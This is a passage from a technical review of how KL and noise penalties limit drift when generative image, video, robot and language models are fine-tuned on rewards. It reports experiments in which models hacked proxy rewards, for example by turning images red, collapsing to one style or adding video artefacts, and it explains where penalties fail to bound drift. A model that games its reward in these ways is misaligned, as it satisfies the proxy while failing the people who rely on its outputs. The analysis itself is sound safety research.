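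A developer can check the approximation after training. With d = 32,768, computing the Jacobian of f takes 32,768 backward passes per noise vector, which is far too many for training but feasible for a few dozen vectors in an audit. The audit would show whether the omitted terms come to 1 nat or 100. If two different starting vectors produce the same corrected noise, the formula misses part of the density at that point and understates the divergence.

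### What the hypernetwork experiments found

Eyring and colleagues first tested a reward that is easy to hack, the redness of an image, measured as the red channel minus the average of the green and blue channels. They trained SANA-Sprint, a text-to-image model that can work in one step, on 30 prompts and tested it on four others, for a parrot, a dolphin, a train and a car. Fine-tuning the generator directly, with low-rank updates and no penalty, made the images redder until they stopped looking like photographs. This run needed a lower learning rate because, at the original rate, the model produced plain red images after a few training steps. The hypernetwork also increased redness, but with little loss on ImageReward, a learned score of how well an image suits its prompt.

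The main experiment used about 70,000 training prompts, and the reward was a weighted sum of four learned scores. The test was GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. None of its prompts appeared in training.

| Sampling steps | SANA-Sprint | Unpenalised low-rank fine-tuning | Noise hypernetwork |
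|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Direct fine-tuning made the model worse at following prompts, even though the reward was supposed to measure that, and the decline grew with the number of steps. The hypernetwork improved the model at every number of steps, even though training used only one. It adds one network evaluation per image, but this does not explain the gain, because one step with the hypernetwork scored 0.75 and two steps without it scored 0.72. Scores also rose on two other generators, from 0.49 to 0.57 on SD-Turbo and from 0.68 to 0.72 on FLUX-schnell.

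These results are stronger evidence for the method as a whole than for the penalty. Unlike the hypernetwork, the fine-tuned model had no penalty and its generator weights could change. Training a hypernetwork without the ½‖f‖² term would show how much of the benefit comes from freezing the generator alone.

The diversity measurements are consistent with the concern about shrinking noise. Eyring and colleagues generated 50 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts. The average perceptual distance between images for the same prompt fell from 0.608 to 0.592, and their average similarity, measured with the vision network DINOv2, rose from 0.780 to 0.825. The researchers describe diversity as roughly unchanged, and the model clearly did not collapse. But if distance is taken as one minus the DINOv2 similarity, the images moved about a fifth closer together.

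### A bound that does not need the Jacobian

LeNO, which came after noise hypernetworks, adds randomness to the correction and gets a true upper bound in return. As *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* describes, a network computes an average correction μ(z), and the method draws the actual correction at random around it:

a = η·μ(z) + σ·ε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise.

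It adds a to z and rescales the result to the original length of z. In the image experiments, η was 0.3 and σ was 0.2.

The proof compares this procedure with one in which μ is always zero. With μ = 0, the correction pushes z in a random direction that has nothing to do with the reward. By symmetry, the new direction is uniform over the sphere whatever the length of z, and rescaling preserves the length, so the output is again exactly standard Gaussian noise. The pair (z, a) then has a known distribution in both procedures, and the two differ only in the mean of a. The divergence between Gaussians with the same spread and different means has a simple formula. Since both procedures apply the same function to (z, a), the data-processing inequality gives

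KL(q‖p₀) ≤ η²/(2σ²) · E‖μ(z)‖².

Applying the inequality again, this time to the frozen generator, shows that the same number bounds the divergence between the images. The proof works even if the map from old noise to new noise is not invertible.

The bound can be far above the true divergence. For an average shift s = η·μ, it equals ‖s‖²/(2σ²), which at σ = 0.2 is 25 times the hypernetwork's ½‖s‖². When the shift is the same for every noise vector, ½‖s‖² is the exact divergence of the hypernetwork's corrected noise, so LeNO's guaranteed bound is very loose in such cases. The guarantee also requires drawing the random part at inference with the same σ. A developer who removed the random part to make the outputs reproducible would lose the guarantee, because the bound grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

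A valid bound can still be too large to be reassuring. In LeNO's image training, the bound has a weight of only 0.01 against rewards that the method rescales within each group of samples. Anyone who relies on it as a safeguard should record its value in nats at the end of training.

The randomness also removes the need for reward gradients. For each starting vector, LeNO draws 32 corrections, scores the resulting images, and moves μ towards the corrections that did better than the group's average. The reward can therefore be any program that returns a number. For comparison, the researchers retrained noise hypernetworks on SDXL-Turbo, another one-step generator, separately for each of three rewards:

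| Training reward | SDXL-Turbo | Noise hypernetwork | LeNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.339 | 5.382 | 5.460 |
| PickScore | 21.932 | 21.951 | 22.715 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.939 | 1.019 |

The hypernetworks kept their default settings apart from the reward, and those settings may not suit rewards on such different scales. With the combined reward on SANA-Sprint, the methods came out nearly level: GenEval rose from 0.67 to 0.70 with LeNO and to 0.71 with the hypernetwork. (The same base model scored 0.70 in Eyring and colleagues' own tests, so only scores from the same paper are comparable.)

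LeNO's models had 99% to 106% of SDXL-Turbo's diversity when measured after 800 training steps, though the listed training length is 5,000. Each model also improved on the two rewards it was not trained on. This is only mild evidence against reward hacking, because all three rewards approximate human taste in pictures and may share the same flaws.

An experiment with different penalty weights partly fills the gap in the hypernetwork results. With ImageReward as the training reward, the average gain was 0.19 with no penalty, 0.25 at a weight of 0.01, 0.14 at 0.1 and 0.01 at 1. A light penalty may help training, but the reported spread is about 0.1 for each of the first two figures, so the difference between them could be chance. The experiment also measured only the training reward, so it cannot show whether the penalty prevents reward hacking.

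The protein experiments show why black-box rewards matter. The generator, Riemannian MeanFlow, produces the backbone of a protein in one step. To score a backbone, one program designs amino-acid sequences for it and another predicts how they would fold. A backbone counts as *designable* if the best prediction lies within 2 ångströms of it. This measure is a proxy, since a program predicts the fold. No gradient flows through this pipeline, so the hypernetwork's training method cannot be used. LeNO raised the designable share from 15% to 31% for the medium-sized generator and from 29% to 42% for the large one. A separate search for each protein, with 480 scored attempts, reached 28% and 40%. LeNO needed about 36,000 scores in training and none afterwards, so it needs fewer scores in total than the search after about 75 proteins. The backbones became slightly more alike, with average pairwise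 similarity rising from 0.34 to 0.38 for the medium-sized generator and from 0.35 to 0.38 for the large one.

LeNO was also tested on DF-GAN, an image generator. Such generators usually have fewer noise dimensions than output dimensions, so a KL penalty on DF-GAN's images would probably be infinite after any weight update. The evidence from this test is a few sample images from before and after correction.

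### Optimising one noise vector at a time

Both hypernetworks and LeNO grew out of methods that search for good noise separately for each image. In *direct noise optimisation*, a developer draws a noise vector, generates an image, and repeatedly adjusts the noise in the direction that raises the reward. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, adjusting both the starting noise and the noise that the sampler adds at each of 50 steps. Five minutes of optimisation per image raised the average aesthetic score from 5.4 to 8.6.

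The search can hack the reward even though the generator is frozen. When Tang and colleagues asked for a black duck and rewarded brightness, the duck was white after 50 updates. They attribute this to noise vectors that a Gaussian would almost never produce. A vector of 32,768 standard Gaussian numbers nearly always has a length between 178 and 184. The zero vector has the highest density, but its length is 0, and a generator trained only on typical noise may turn it into nonsense.

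Their remedy is a *probability regulariser* that tests whether a vector looks like Gaussian noise. It cuts the vector into m pieces of k numbers each, usually two, and measures how far the average piece is from zero and how far the covariance of the pieces is from that of independent noise. Standard inequalities bound the probability of each deviation. For the average, a deviation of M has probability at most 2·exp(−mM²/(2k)). The method repeats the test on randomly shuffled copies of the vector to catch patterns that a single ordering would miss, and adds the logarithms of the bounds to the reward.

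The regulariser slowed optimisation slightly, but at the same brightness the images matched their prompts better. The effect was weaker for rewards that imitate human preferences. When the aesthetic score was the reward, the regulariser stopped two other preference scores from falling.

This test evaluates each noise vector separately, so it cannot replace the KL divergence. A procedure that returned the same typical noise vector for every request would pass the test but produce the same image every time.

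ReNO, an earlier method by several of the hypernetwork researchers, applies this kind of search to one-step generators, where the gradient does not pass through a long chain of steps. On SANA-Sprint, it scored 0.81 on GenEval, against 0.75 for the hypernetwork, but took 30 seconds per image instead of 0.3. The search can also get stuck. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) shows examples in which requested objects are still missing after many updates, and recommends starting from several noise vectors.

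### MIRA's objection

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that no constraint on the noise is enough, because a tiny change to a noise vector can produce a very different image. The proof uses a simple sampler that multiplies its state by a number θ at each step and adds fresh noise. With unit noise and many steps, the divergence between the final distributions of runs started from z₁ and z₂ is about ½(θ² − 1)(z₁ − z₂)². If θ = 100, a starting gap of 0.1 leads to a divergence of about 50 nats.

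The calculation is right, but it compares two *fixed* starting points. Treated as distributions, two different points have infinite divergence, so the data-processing inequality allows the outputs to differ by any amount. A noise penalty like LeNO's compares two distributions of starting points. Suppose that the starting noise in the same sampler is Gaussian with variance 1, and that training shifts its mean by 0.1. The noise divergence is 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats, and the output divergence is just below that, even at θ = 100, because the sampler magnifies the spread of the starting noise by the same enormous factor as the shift.

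The old and new models may produce completely different images from the same random seed, however small the noise divergence. But a developer who wants to know whether the new model produces forbidden images more often needs the divergence between distributions.

The objection applies to the hypernetwork's squared penalty if nothing limits how quickly f varies. For example, a correction that rounds each noise value to the nearest hundredth moves each value by at most 0.005, and the squared penalty is about 0.000004 per value. But the rounded noise takes only discrete values, and a Gaussian gives each of them probability zero, so the true divergence is infinite. If the generator were sensitive enough, a correction of this kind could pick out a high-reward image near every starting vector with almost no penalty. The condition L < 1 rules out exact rounding, which is another reason to check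 it.

Zhai and colleagues propose penalising the change in the image distribution instead. They start from the path divergence between a run from the original vector z₀ and a run from the optimised vector z, and derive the approximation

Σ σₜ² · ( ‖s(xₜ|z₀)‖² − ‖s(xₜ|z)‖² ),

where σₜ is the noise level at step t and s is the *score*, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the image. In the derivation, both scores refer to the same states xₜ, and the average cannot be negative. The published algorithm, however, runs the sampler from z₀, stores the sum of the squared scores as S₀, then runs it from z to get S, and uses S₀ − S.

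Unlike a KL divergence, this quantity can be negative, because exchanging z and z₀ reverses its sign. Zhai and colleagues report small negative values and attribute them to sampling variance. More samples would not solve the problem, because the average of S can also exceed that of S₀. Whenever S exceeds S₀, the penalty becomes a bonus. MIRA's regulariser may still be a useful heuristic, but its value does not bound drift.

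The images do improve by other measures. In a study, 100 participants preferred MIRA's images to those of direct noise optimisation in 80% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 56% on the larger SDXL. MIRA won 63% of comparisons against ReNO on SDXL-Turbo. Its images were also closer to a set of 900 ordinary Stable Diffusion images, at a distance of 0.063, compared with 0.281 for direct noise optimisation with its probability regulariser.

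These comparisons do not hold the reward constant. MIRA's average aesthetic score was 5.65, barely above the base model's 5.37, while direct noise optimisation reached 9.04. Stopping direct noise optimisation at 5.65 might have preserved the images just as well. Zhai and colleagues also report high win rates with GPT-4o as the judge, but they instructed it to favour soft lighting and to mark down vivid colours and heavy sharpening, which are typical defects of images with extreme aesthetic scores.

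### Steering robots through their noise

Some robots use *diffusion policies*, which turn noise and the current observations into the next movements. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) optimises this noise. According to Eyring and colleagues, who cite the paper, the robots adapted efficiently and kept the capabilities they had already learned.

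A frozen policy can only make movements that the original policy could have produced from some noise vector, but those movements may have been unlikely. If the steering network always chooses the same noise for a given observation, the divergence of that noise from its original distribution is infinite, and a movement that the original policy made once in a million attempts can become routine. To limit this, the developer has to keep the chosen noise random and penalise that divergence.

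The penalty also has to cover the whole task. The robot's surroundings respond to a given movement in the same way under both policies, so the divergence between complete episodes is at most the sum of the average noise divergences of the individual decisions. At 0.02 nats per decision, the divergence over 500 decisions can reach 10 nats. That is enough for an accident that happens in one in a million episodes under the reference policy to happen in most episodes under the fine-tuned one.

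## Penalising the sampling path when the output density is unknown

When a diffusion model has a random sampler, a developer can penalise the divergence between the fine-tuned and reference models' sampling paths instead of the unknown divergence between their finished images. The path divergence is an upper bound on the image divergence, though some common shortcuts make the bound invalid.

### From steps to a bound

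Let μ(xₜ) be the centre of the Gaussian from which the fine-tuned model draws the state after xₜ, and σₜ its standard deviation. Fine-tuning changes the centre but not σₜ. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same spread is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance. Both models start from the same noise, so adding up the steps gives

KL(paths) = E Σ ‖μ(xₜ) − μ₀(xₜ)‖² / (2σₜ²),

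where μ₀ is the reference's centre and the average runs over paths of the fine-tuned model. To estimate it, the developer saves the states that the fine-tuned model passes through and has the reference predict the next centre from each one. This takes one extra network evaluation per step. No term can be negative, so a small batch never gives a negative estimate, as it can for a language model.

The finished image is the last state of the path, so by the data-processing inequality the divergence between the two models' image distributions is at most the divergence between their path distributions.

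The bound can be loose. Suppose a sampler takes two steps, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. After fine-tuning, the first step lands on average 0.3 higher than the reference's would from the same state, and the second lands 0.3 lower. The shifts cancel, so the distribution of finished images is exactly the same. But each step contributes 0.3²/(2 × 0.1²) = 4.5 nats, so the path divergence is 9 nats, and penalising it would discourage a change that has no effect on the output distribution.

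Small changes also add up quickly in high dimensions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), the image model used in several experiments below, works on 512 × 512 pixel images compressed to 65,536 numbers. If σₜ is 0.1 and every number in the predicted centre moves by 0.001, a single step contributes 3.3 nats.

### The velocity penalty for flow models

In a flow model, let t run from 1 (noise) to 0 (the finished image), and let v be the velocity that the network predicts. To give the steps of the usual deterministic sampler a density, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add noise to each step and adjust the velocity to compensate, so that the pretrained model's states keep the same distribution at every t. The steps are then Gaussian, and each one contributes

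(Δt/2) · (1/σ + σ(1 − t)/(2t))² · ‖v − v₀‖²

to the path divergence. Here Δt is the length of the step, σ the noise level and v₀ the reference's velocity at the same state. With Liu and colleagues' choice of σ = a·√(t/(1 − t)), the weight on the squared velocity difference simplifies to

½(a/2 + 1/a)² · Δt · (1 − t)/t.

The first factor is 1.6 at the value they use, a = 0.7, and 50 at a = 0.1. Its minimum is 1, at a = √2. For the same velocity differences at the same states, the path divergence is about 32 times as large at a = 0.1 as at a = 0.7, so a figure in nats means little unless the developer also reports a.

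Without noise, the path divergence is infinite, because two deterministic samplers that leave the same point at different velocities follow different paths, even if their images end up almost identical. A developer can drop the 1/σ² and penalise the plain squared velocity difference, which stays finite but no longer bounds the output divergence. Along two deterministic flows, the output divergence grows at a rate equal to the average product of the velocity difference and the difference between the two scores (the gradients of the log-densities). The penalty limits only the velocity difference. Like the squared penalty on noise corrections, it can miss a velocity change that is small everywhere but varies sharply between nearby states.

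The same problem arises when a developer trains with a noisy sampler and deploys a deterministic one. The two samplers match only if the velocity and the score satisfy a fixed relation, which the network learns in pretraining and may lose in reward training. Liu and colleagues train on 10 noisy steps but monitor training with images from 40 deterministic steps. Their penalty bounds the drift of the noisy sampler but not that of the deterministic one.

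Changing the weights over time can also break the bound. The correct weight is proportional to (1 − t)/t, so it is 81 times as large at t = 0.1, near the end of sampling, as at t = 0.9. A penalty with equal weights undercounts late changes. The developer can recover a bound by multiplying the penalty by the largest ratio of correct weight to actual weight over all steps, though this bound may be very loose.

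Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, wrote the losses of more than a dozen reward-tuning methods in one common form and found many different time weights. Some methods, such as TempFlow-GRPO, apply the extra weight to the reward and keep the correct weights on the divergence. The divergence is still a valid measure of drift, but the method in effect uses a different β at each step, so training no longer aims for the tilted distribution.

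### The ELBO as a stand-in for log-likelihood

Some methods train on finished images without storing the paths that led to them. They estimate the log-ratio of the two models from the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO), a quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood. Let q be the process that gradually adds noise to a finished image x₀. For any model p,

log p(x₀) ≥ E_q[ log p(x₀, …, x_T) − log q(x₁, …, x_T | x₀) ].

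The right-hand side is the ELBO. It is lower than the log-likelihood by the KL divergence between q's distribution over the noisy states given x₀ and the model's posterior over those states given x₀.

For the flow models above, the difference between the two models' ELBOs becomes a comparison of prediction errors. The developer mixes the image with Gaussian noise ε to get xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and both networks try to predict the true velocity, ε − x₀. The estimate is then

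log(π/π₀) ≈ ∫ (1 − t)/t · E[ ‖v₀ − (ε − x₀)‖² − ‖v − (ε − x₀)‖² ] dt.

An image counts as more likely under the fine-tuned model than under the reference if the fine-tuned model predicts the velocity better. As with diffusion language models, the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound.

The two-step sampler shows how wrong the estimate can be. Suppose that q exactly reverses the reference sampler, so the reference's ELBO equals its log-likelihood. The fine-tuned model produces the same images by a detour that q does not follow, so its ELBO is on average 9 nats below its log-likelihood. The estimated divergence is then −9 nats, although the true divergence is zero. If a developer subtracted this estimate from the reward as a penalty, the model would be rewarded for the detour and could lower its penalty by getting worse at denoising its own images.

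Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, use the ELBO difference to estimate the log-ratio and fit it to the reward. At the optimum of KL-penalised training, the reward equals β times the log-ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. They remove this constant by generating several images per prompt and subtracting the group average from both the rewards and the estimated log-ratios. They then train the model so that the centred rewards match β times the centred log-ratios. For simplicity, they set the time weight to 1, so the error terms no longer bound the image's log-likelihood.

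Their log-ratio is measured against a moving reference, so they add a KL penalty that ties the model to the original pretrained one. As the reference for this penalty, they use the pretrained model with *classifier-free guidance*, which strengthens the influence of the prompt and which most users of image models switch on. The choice matters for any path penalty, because if users only see the guided reference, a penalty toward the unguided one keeps the fine-tuned model close to a version they never used.

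### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M, with and without the velocity penalty, on three rewards: GenEval's object checks, the accuracy of written text in the image, and PickScore, a learned model of human preference. They set β to 0.04 for the first two rewards and 0.01 for PickScore. For each prompt, the model generated 24 images, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. To look for reward hacking, they then scored images for unrelated prompts with DeQA, which measures visible defects such as distortion, and with ImageReward.

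| Training reward | Penalty | Task score before | Task score after | DeQA (4.07 before) | ImageReward (0.87 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | No | 0.63 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.59 | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.59 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

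For the two rule-based rewards, the penalty preserved nearly all of the image quality with almost no loss in task score. These runs are better evidence that a penalty helps than the noise hypernetwork experiments, because their two arms differ only in whether they include the penalty.

With PickScore, quality did not fall even without the penalty, perhaps because PickScore resembles the quality measures. But the unpenalised model's images converged on a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. The evidence for this loss of variety is sample images, not a diversity score.

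Liu and colleagues report that penalised runs took longer to reach the same reward as unpenalised runs but produced better images at that reward, so the penalty did more than early stopping would have. They also found that reward hacking still occurred on some prompts.

Comparing these penalties with figures for language models requires checking the units. Flow-GRPO's loss averages the divergence over the sampling steps, so with 10 steps the path divergence is 10 times the average. Some programs may also average over the numbers in the image. For SD3.5-M, a logged value of 0.0001 per number per step would then mean 6.6 nats per step and 66 nats for the path.

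### Artefacts at a stable divergence

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* that controlling the path divergence did not prevent reward hacking in video. They trained Nvidia's Cosmos2.5 with Flow-GRPO and raised β to 0.1, the highest value they tried. The divergence levelled off about midway through training, but videos from later checkpoints showed unrealistic noise textures. In a separate comparison after 256 training iterations, people preferred the original model's videos to Flow-GRPO's.

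Ye and colleagues attribute the problem to the states at which the penalty compares the models. These states come from the fine-tuned model, which gradually moves into regions where the reference had little training. The reference's predictions are unreliable there, and both networks may predict the same bad next step. The difference at each step can therefore stay small while the states drift a long way.

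This explanation is plausible, but the bound still holds. The path divergence includes the steps that led into the unfamiliar region, so it rises if the fine-tuned model goes there much more often than the reference. However, a stable divergence may still be high enough to let a rare defect become common. The sampler may also have contributed, because Flow-GRPO trained with 10 sampling steps and the test videos used 35.

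DDRL penalises the forward divergence from a dataset to the model. The developer takes a real video, adds noise and penalises the model's error in removing it, which is the ordinary loss for training a diffusion model. Only the fine-tuned model's likelihood is unknown, and replacing it with the ELBO, a lower bound, can only make the estimated divergence larger. With the correct time weights, the loss is therefore an upper bound on the forward divergence, up to a constant that training cannot change. DDRL does not need the reference in memory, and samples from the reference can replace real data.

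Fifteen people, about half of whom had co-written the paper, compared pairs of videos without knowing which model had made them. They preferred DDRL's videos to the original model's in all eight settings, by margins of 4 to 23 percentage points. For the smaller Cosmos model on text prompts, DDRL raised the reward from 0.41 to 0.60, while Flow-GRPO left it at 0.41. DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty, reached 0.72, but the raters preferred DDRL's videos by 10.5 points.

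DDRL also worked with generated images in place of real data, raising SD3.5-M's text accuracy from 0.57 to 0.82. Flow-GRPO reached 0.85, but people preferred DDRL's images by 22 points.

The theory behind DDRL covers a slightly different algorithm from the one in these experiments. Simply exchanging the reverse divergence for the forward one changes the optimum. Ye and colleagues prove that transforming the reward by λ(u) = −exp(−u) restores the tilted distribution, but their practical algorithm leaves λ out, along with the time weights. Without λ, the optimum is

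π(y) = π₀(y) / (c − r(y)/β),

where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-answer example at β = 1, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.21, 0.03 and 0.77, compared with 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 under the tilted distribution. At β = 0.5, A keeps a probability of 0.11, compared with 0.017. The practical objective therefore moves further at first but abandons alternatives more slowly as β falls. (DDRL also rescales rewards within each group, so these figures are only a guide.)

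For safety, a more serious weakness is that the forward divergence penalises new behaviour only slightly. If 10% of a model's outputs are of a kind the dataset never contains and the rest follow the data, the forward divergence is −log 0.9, or about 0.11 nats, while the reverse divergence is infinite. Good videos on ordinary prompts do not rule out a small share of outputs that the reference would never have produced.

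Developers who do not train with DDRL can still use the diffusion loss to check for reward hacking. Ye and colleagues found that when the loss rose by more than 10% after reward training, the model had usually hacked the reward. Measuring it requires held-out images or videos but no human judges.

### Penalising only the uncertain samples

*GARDO* applies the velocity penalty only to the samples whose reward looks least trustworthy, about 10% of them, to avoid holding back good ones. For each image, it computes the share of other images in the batch that the image beats on the proxy reward, then subtracts the average of the same share under two other reward models, an aesthetic score and ImageReward. The difference is the image's uncertainty. An image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% on the other two measures has an uncertainty of 0.75 and is probably penalised. The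 fraction of penalised samples grows by a tenth when the batch's average uncertainty exceeds its recent maximum, and shrinks by a tenth when it falls below the recent minimum.

Two other changes accompany the gate. GARDO replaces the reference with the current model from time to time, and it gives more credit to good images that look unlike the others for the same prompt. After 2,000 training steps on GenEval with SD3.5-M, the results were:

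| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| Penalty on all samples | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity credit | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

HPSv3 and PickScore are learned preference scores that were not used in training. GARDO reached the same task score as unpenalised training and avoided most of the damage to quality. The full penalty protected quality better, but its task score was much lower after the same number of steps. GARDO's model also drew exactly ten objects in 38% of attempts, after training on one to nine. The original model did so in 1% of attempts, and a model trained with the full penalty at the same β of 0.04 did so in 9%.

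The table doesn't show how much the gate contributes, because every GARDO run in it also resets the reference. The gated penalty doesn't bound the divergence from the original model, because it skips most samples and, after a reset, measures the distance from a model that has already drifted. The gate relies on disagreement between the reward models, so if a new kind of harmful image scores well on all three, the model can learn to produce it without penalty.

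### Comparing scores for one-step generators

A one-step generator has no sampling path to compare. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *David and Goliath*, instead add noise to its finished images and compare the noisy images with those of a reference diffusion model. Their method, Diff-Instruct*, compares scores at each noise level:

D = ∫ w(t) · E[ d( s(xₜ) − s₀(xₜ) ) ] dt.

Here s is the score of the generator's images after noise of level t, s₀ is the reference's score at that level, w is the weight given to each level, and d measures the size of the difference between the two scores. D is zero only if the two models produce the same distribution of images.

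If d is the squared length and w is half the rate at which the process adds variance, D equals the ordinary KL divergence between the images, apart from any difference that remains at the highest noise level. Diff-Instruct* uses d(y) = √(‖y‖² + c²) − c, which grows roughly in proportion to the length instead of its square when the difference is large. With this choice, D is not in nats, and a developer cannot use it to limit how much more often some behaviour occurs.

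The reference diffusion model supplies s₀. To estimate the unknown s, Diff-Instruct* trains an auxiliary diffusion model on the generator's images. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Freeze the generator, add noise to its latest images and train the auxiliary network to denoise them.
2. Freeze the auxiliary network and update the generator, using the reward and the difference between the auxiliary and reference scores.

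Luo and colleagues prove that the second step follows the gradient of the intended objective if the auxiliary network's scores are exact. In practice, the generator changes at every update, and the auxiliary network can lag behind. Suppose, in one dimension, that the reference's outputs have mean 0 and the generator's have mean m, both with variance 1. Once noise of variance s is added, their scores differ by m/(1 + s). A squared-distance penalty then pulls the generator back with a gradient of 2m/(1 + s)². If the auxiliary network still describes the generator as it was at mean m′, the gradient is 2m′/(1 + s)² instead. When the generator has reached mean 3 and the auxiliary network still describes it at mean 1, the gradient is a third of what it should be.

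The penalty is therefore too weak when the reward is driving the generator away from the reference fastest. If the generator later moves back toward the reference, the penalty is too strong for a while. Before relying on a measured value of D, a developer can freeze the generator, train the auxiliary network on the generator's images until the denoising error stops falling, and measure D again.

The main test used a one-step version of the image model SDXL, with PickScore as the reward. Luo and colleagues compared Diff-Instruct* with Diff-Instruct++, an earlier method that penalises a KL divergence summed over noise levels. With the same reward weight and captions from the COCO photo collection, Diff-Instruct* had an ImageReward score of 0.933, compared with 0.908 for Diff-Instruct++. It also had a lower FID (19.1 compared with 21.4), which means the statistics of its generated images were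 closer to those of real images. Diff-Instruct++ also tended to produce oversaturated, painting-like images.

The choice of divergence may explain this gap better than any resistance to reward hacking. When the researchers trained with each divergence and no explicit reward, the FIDs already differed, at 18.8 and 21.6. Longer training of Diff-Instruct* raised its ImageReward to 0.983 but also its FID to 21.2, about the same as the KL version's.

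### When the reward overwhelms the penalty

Even an accurate penalty does little if the reward's gradient is much larger. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, re-implemented Diff-Instruct++ with its best published settings and measured the size of the reward and divergence gradients. The reward's gradient dominated throughout training. The two gradients also pointed in increasingly different directions, which suggests that the divergence term opposed the reward but was too weak to counteract it. When they switched the reward to HPS v2.1, another learned preference score, the generator collapsed.

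They then removed the divergence term altogether. Their own method, Reward-Instruct (R0 in this paper), combines several rewards with a penalty on changes to the weights. In a test with four-step generators based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it had an FID of 33.8, compared with 55.5 for their version of Diff-Instruct++ and 29.1 for the original multi-step model. It also scored higher on HPS v2.1. This shows that a divergence term in the loss can contribute little, but not that such terms are useless at a higher weight. The experiment also tested only the KL version, not Diff-Instruct*.

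Developers can easily repeat the gradient measurement on their own runs. At an optimum of a penalised objective, the average gradients of the reward and the penalty are equal in size and opposite in direction. If the reward's average gradient is still many times larger than the penalty's late in training, the penalty has not yet stopped the model from moving away from the reference.

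## Measuring drift in language models and agents that use tools

Developers can estimate the reverse divergence of an ordinary language model with little compute throughout training, but this doesn't guarantee that the penalty works. The estimates can be accurate even when the penalty has no effect on the weights, and an agent can learn to take a dangerous action every time while its total divergence stays low.

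### The K1, K2 and K3 estimators

Each output that the fine-tuned model samples gives one estimate of the divergence. The plain estimator, K1, is the log-ratio itself:

K1(y) = log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

K3, which John Schulman proposed in a blog post, adds a correction:

K3(y) = log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + π₀(y)/π(y) − 1.

Over outputs of the fine-tuned model, π₀/π averages to Σ π · π₀/π = Σ π₀ = 1, so the correction averages to zero and K3 has the same average as K1. Schulman's other estimator, K2, is half the square of the log-ratio. For the three-answer example:

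| Answer | Fine-tuned probability | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.59 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.40 | 3.69 | 6.80 | 2.71 |
| Average | | 1.19 | 2.81 | 1.19 |

Unlike K2, K1 and K3 average to the true divergence. K3 is never negative, and its standard deviation is 1.24 compared with 2.05 for K1, so K1 needs nearly three times as many samples for the same precision.

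K3 loses this advantage when the model almost never gives an answer that is likely under the reference. Suppose further training moves the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. Each sampled A then has a K3 of 84.5, and the standard deviation of K3 rises to 8.2, compared with 1.5 for K1. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding agent from Cursor, prefers K1 because the variance of K3 can become very large.

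### Correct estimates with wrong gradients

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, and a correct estimate can have a wrong gradient. A weight change alters the divergence in two ways, by changing how often each output appears and by changing the estimate for that output. If K is K1 or K3, the product rule gives

∇KL = E[ K · ∇log π ] + E[ ∇K ].

If the developer subtracts K from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, training computes only the first term. If the developer adds K to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled outputs as fixed and computes only the second term.

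For K1, the second term is zero. The reference does not change, so ∇K1 = ∇log π, and its average is Σ π · ∇π/π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0. Putting K1 in the loss therefore adds noise but does not constrain the model, however large β is. Putting K1 in the reward gives the whole correct gradient, because the term it leaves out is zero.

To see the sizes involved, suppose the model computes a score for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities with the usual softmax function. With the probabilities in the table above, each version of the penalty pushes C's score down with this strength:

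| Penalty | Push on C's score |
|---|---|
| Correct gradient | 1.00 |
| K1 in the reward | 1.00 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 |
| K2 in the loss | 1.00 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.61 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.39 |

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that using K3 in the loss makes training follow the gradient of the forward divergence instead. Tang and Munos call this effect incidental because it comes entirely from the correction term. Multiplying that term by any number would leave the divergence estimate unbiased but change the strength of the constraint by the same factor.

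Putting K3 in the loss also changes the optimum. For whole answers at β = 1, the optimum is the same as that of DDRL's simplified objective, with C at 0.77 instead of 0.40. For longer texts, developers usually apply K3 to each token separately, and Tang and Munos show that the result is not the gradient of any divergence between whole texts.

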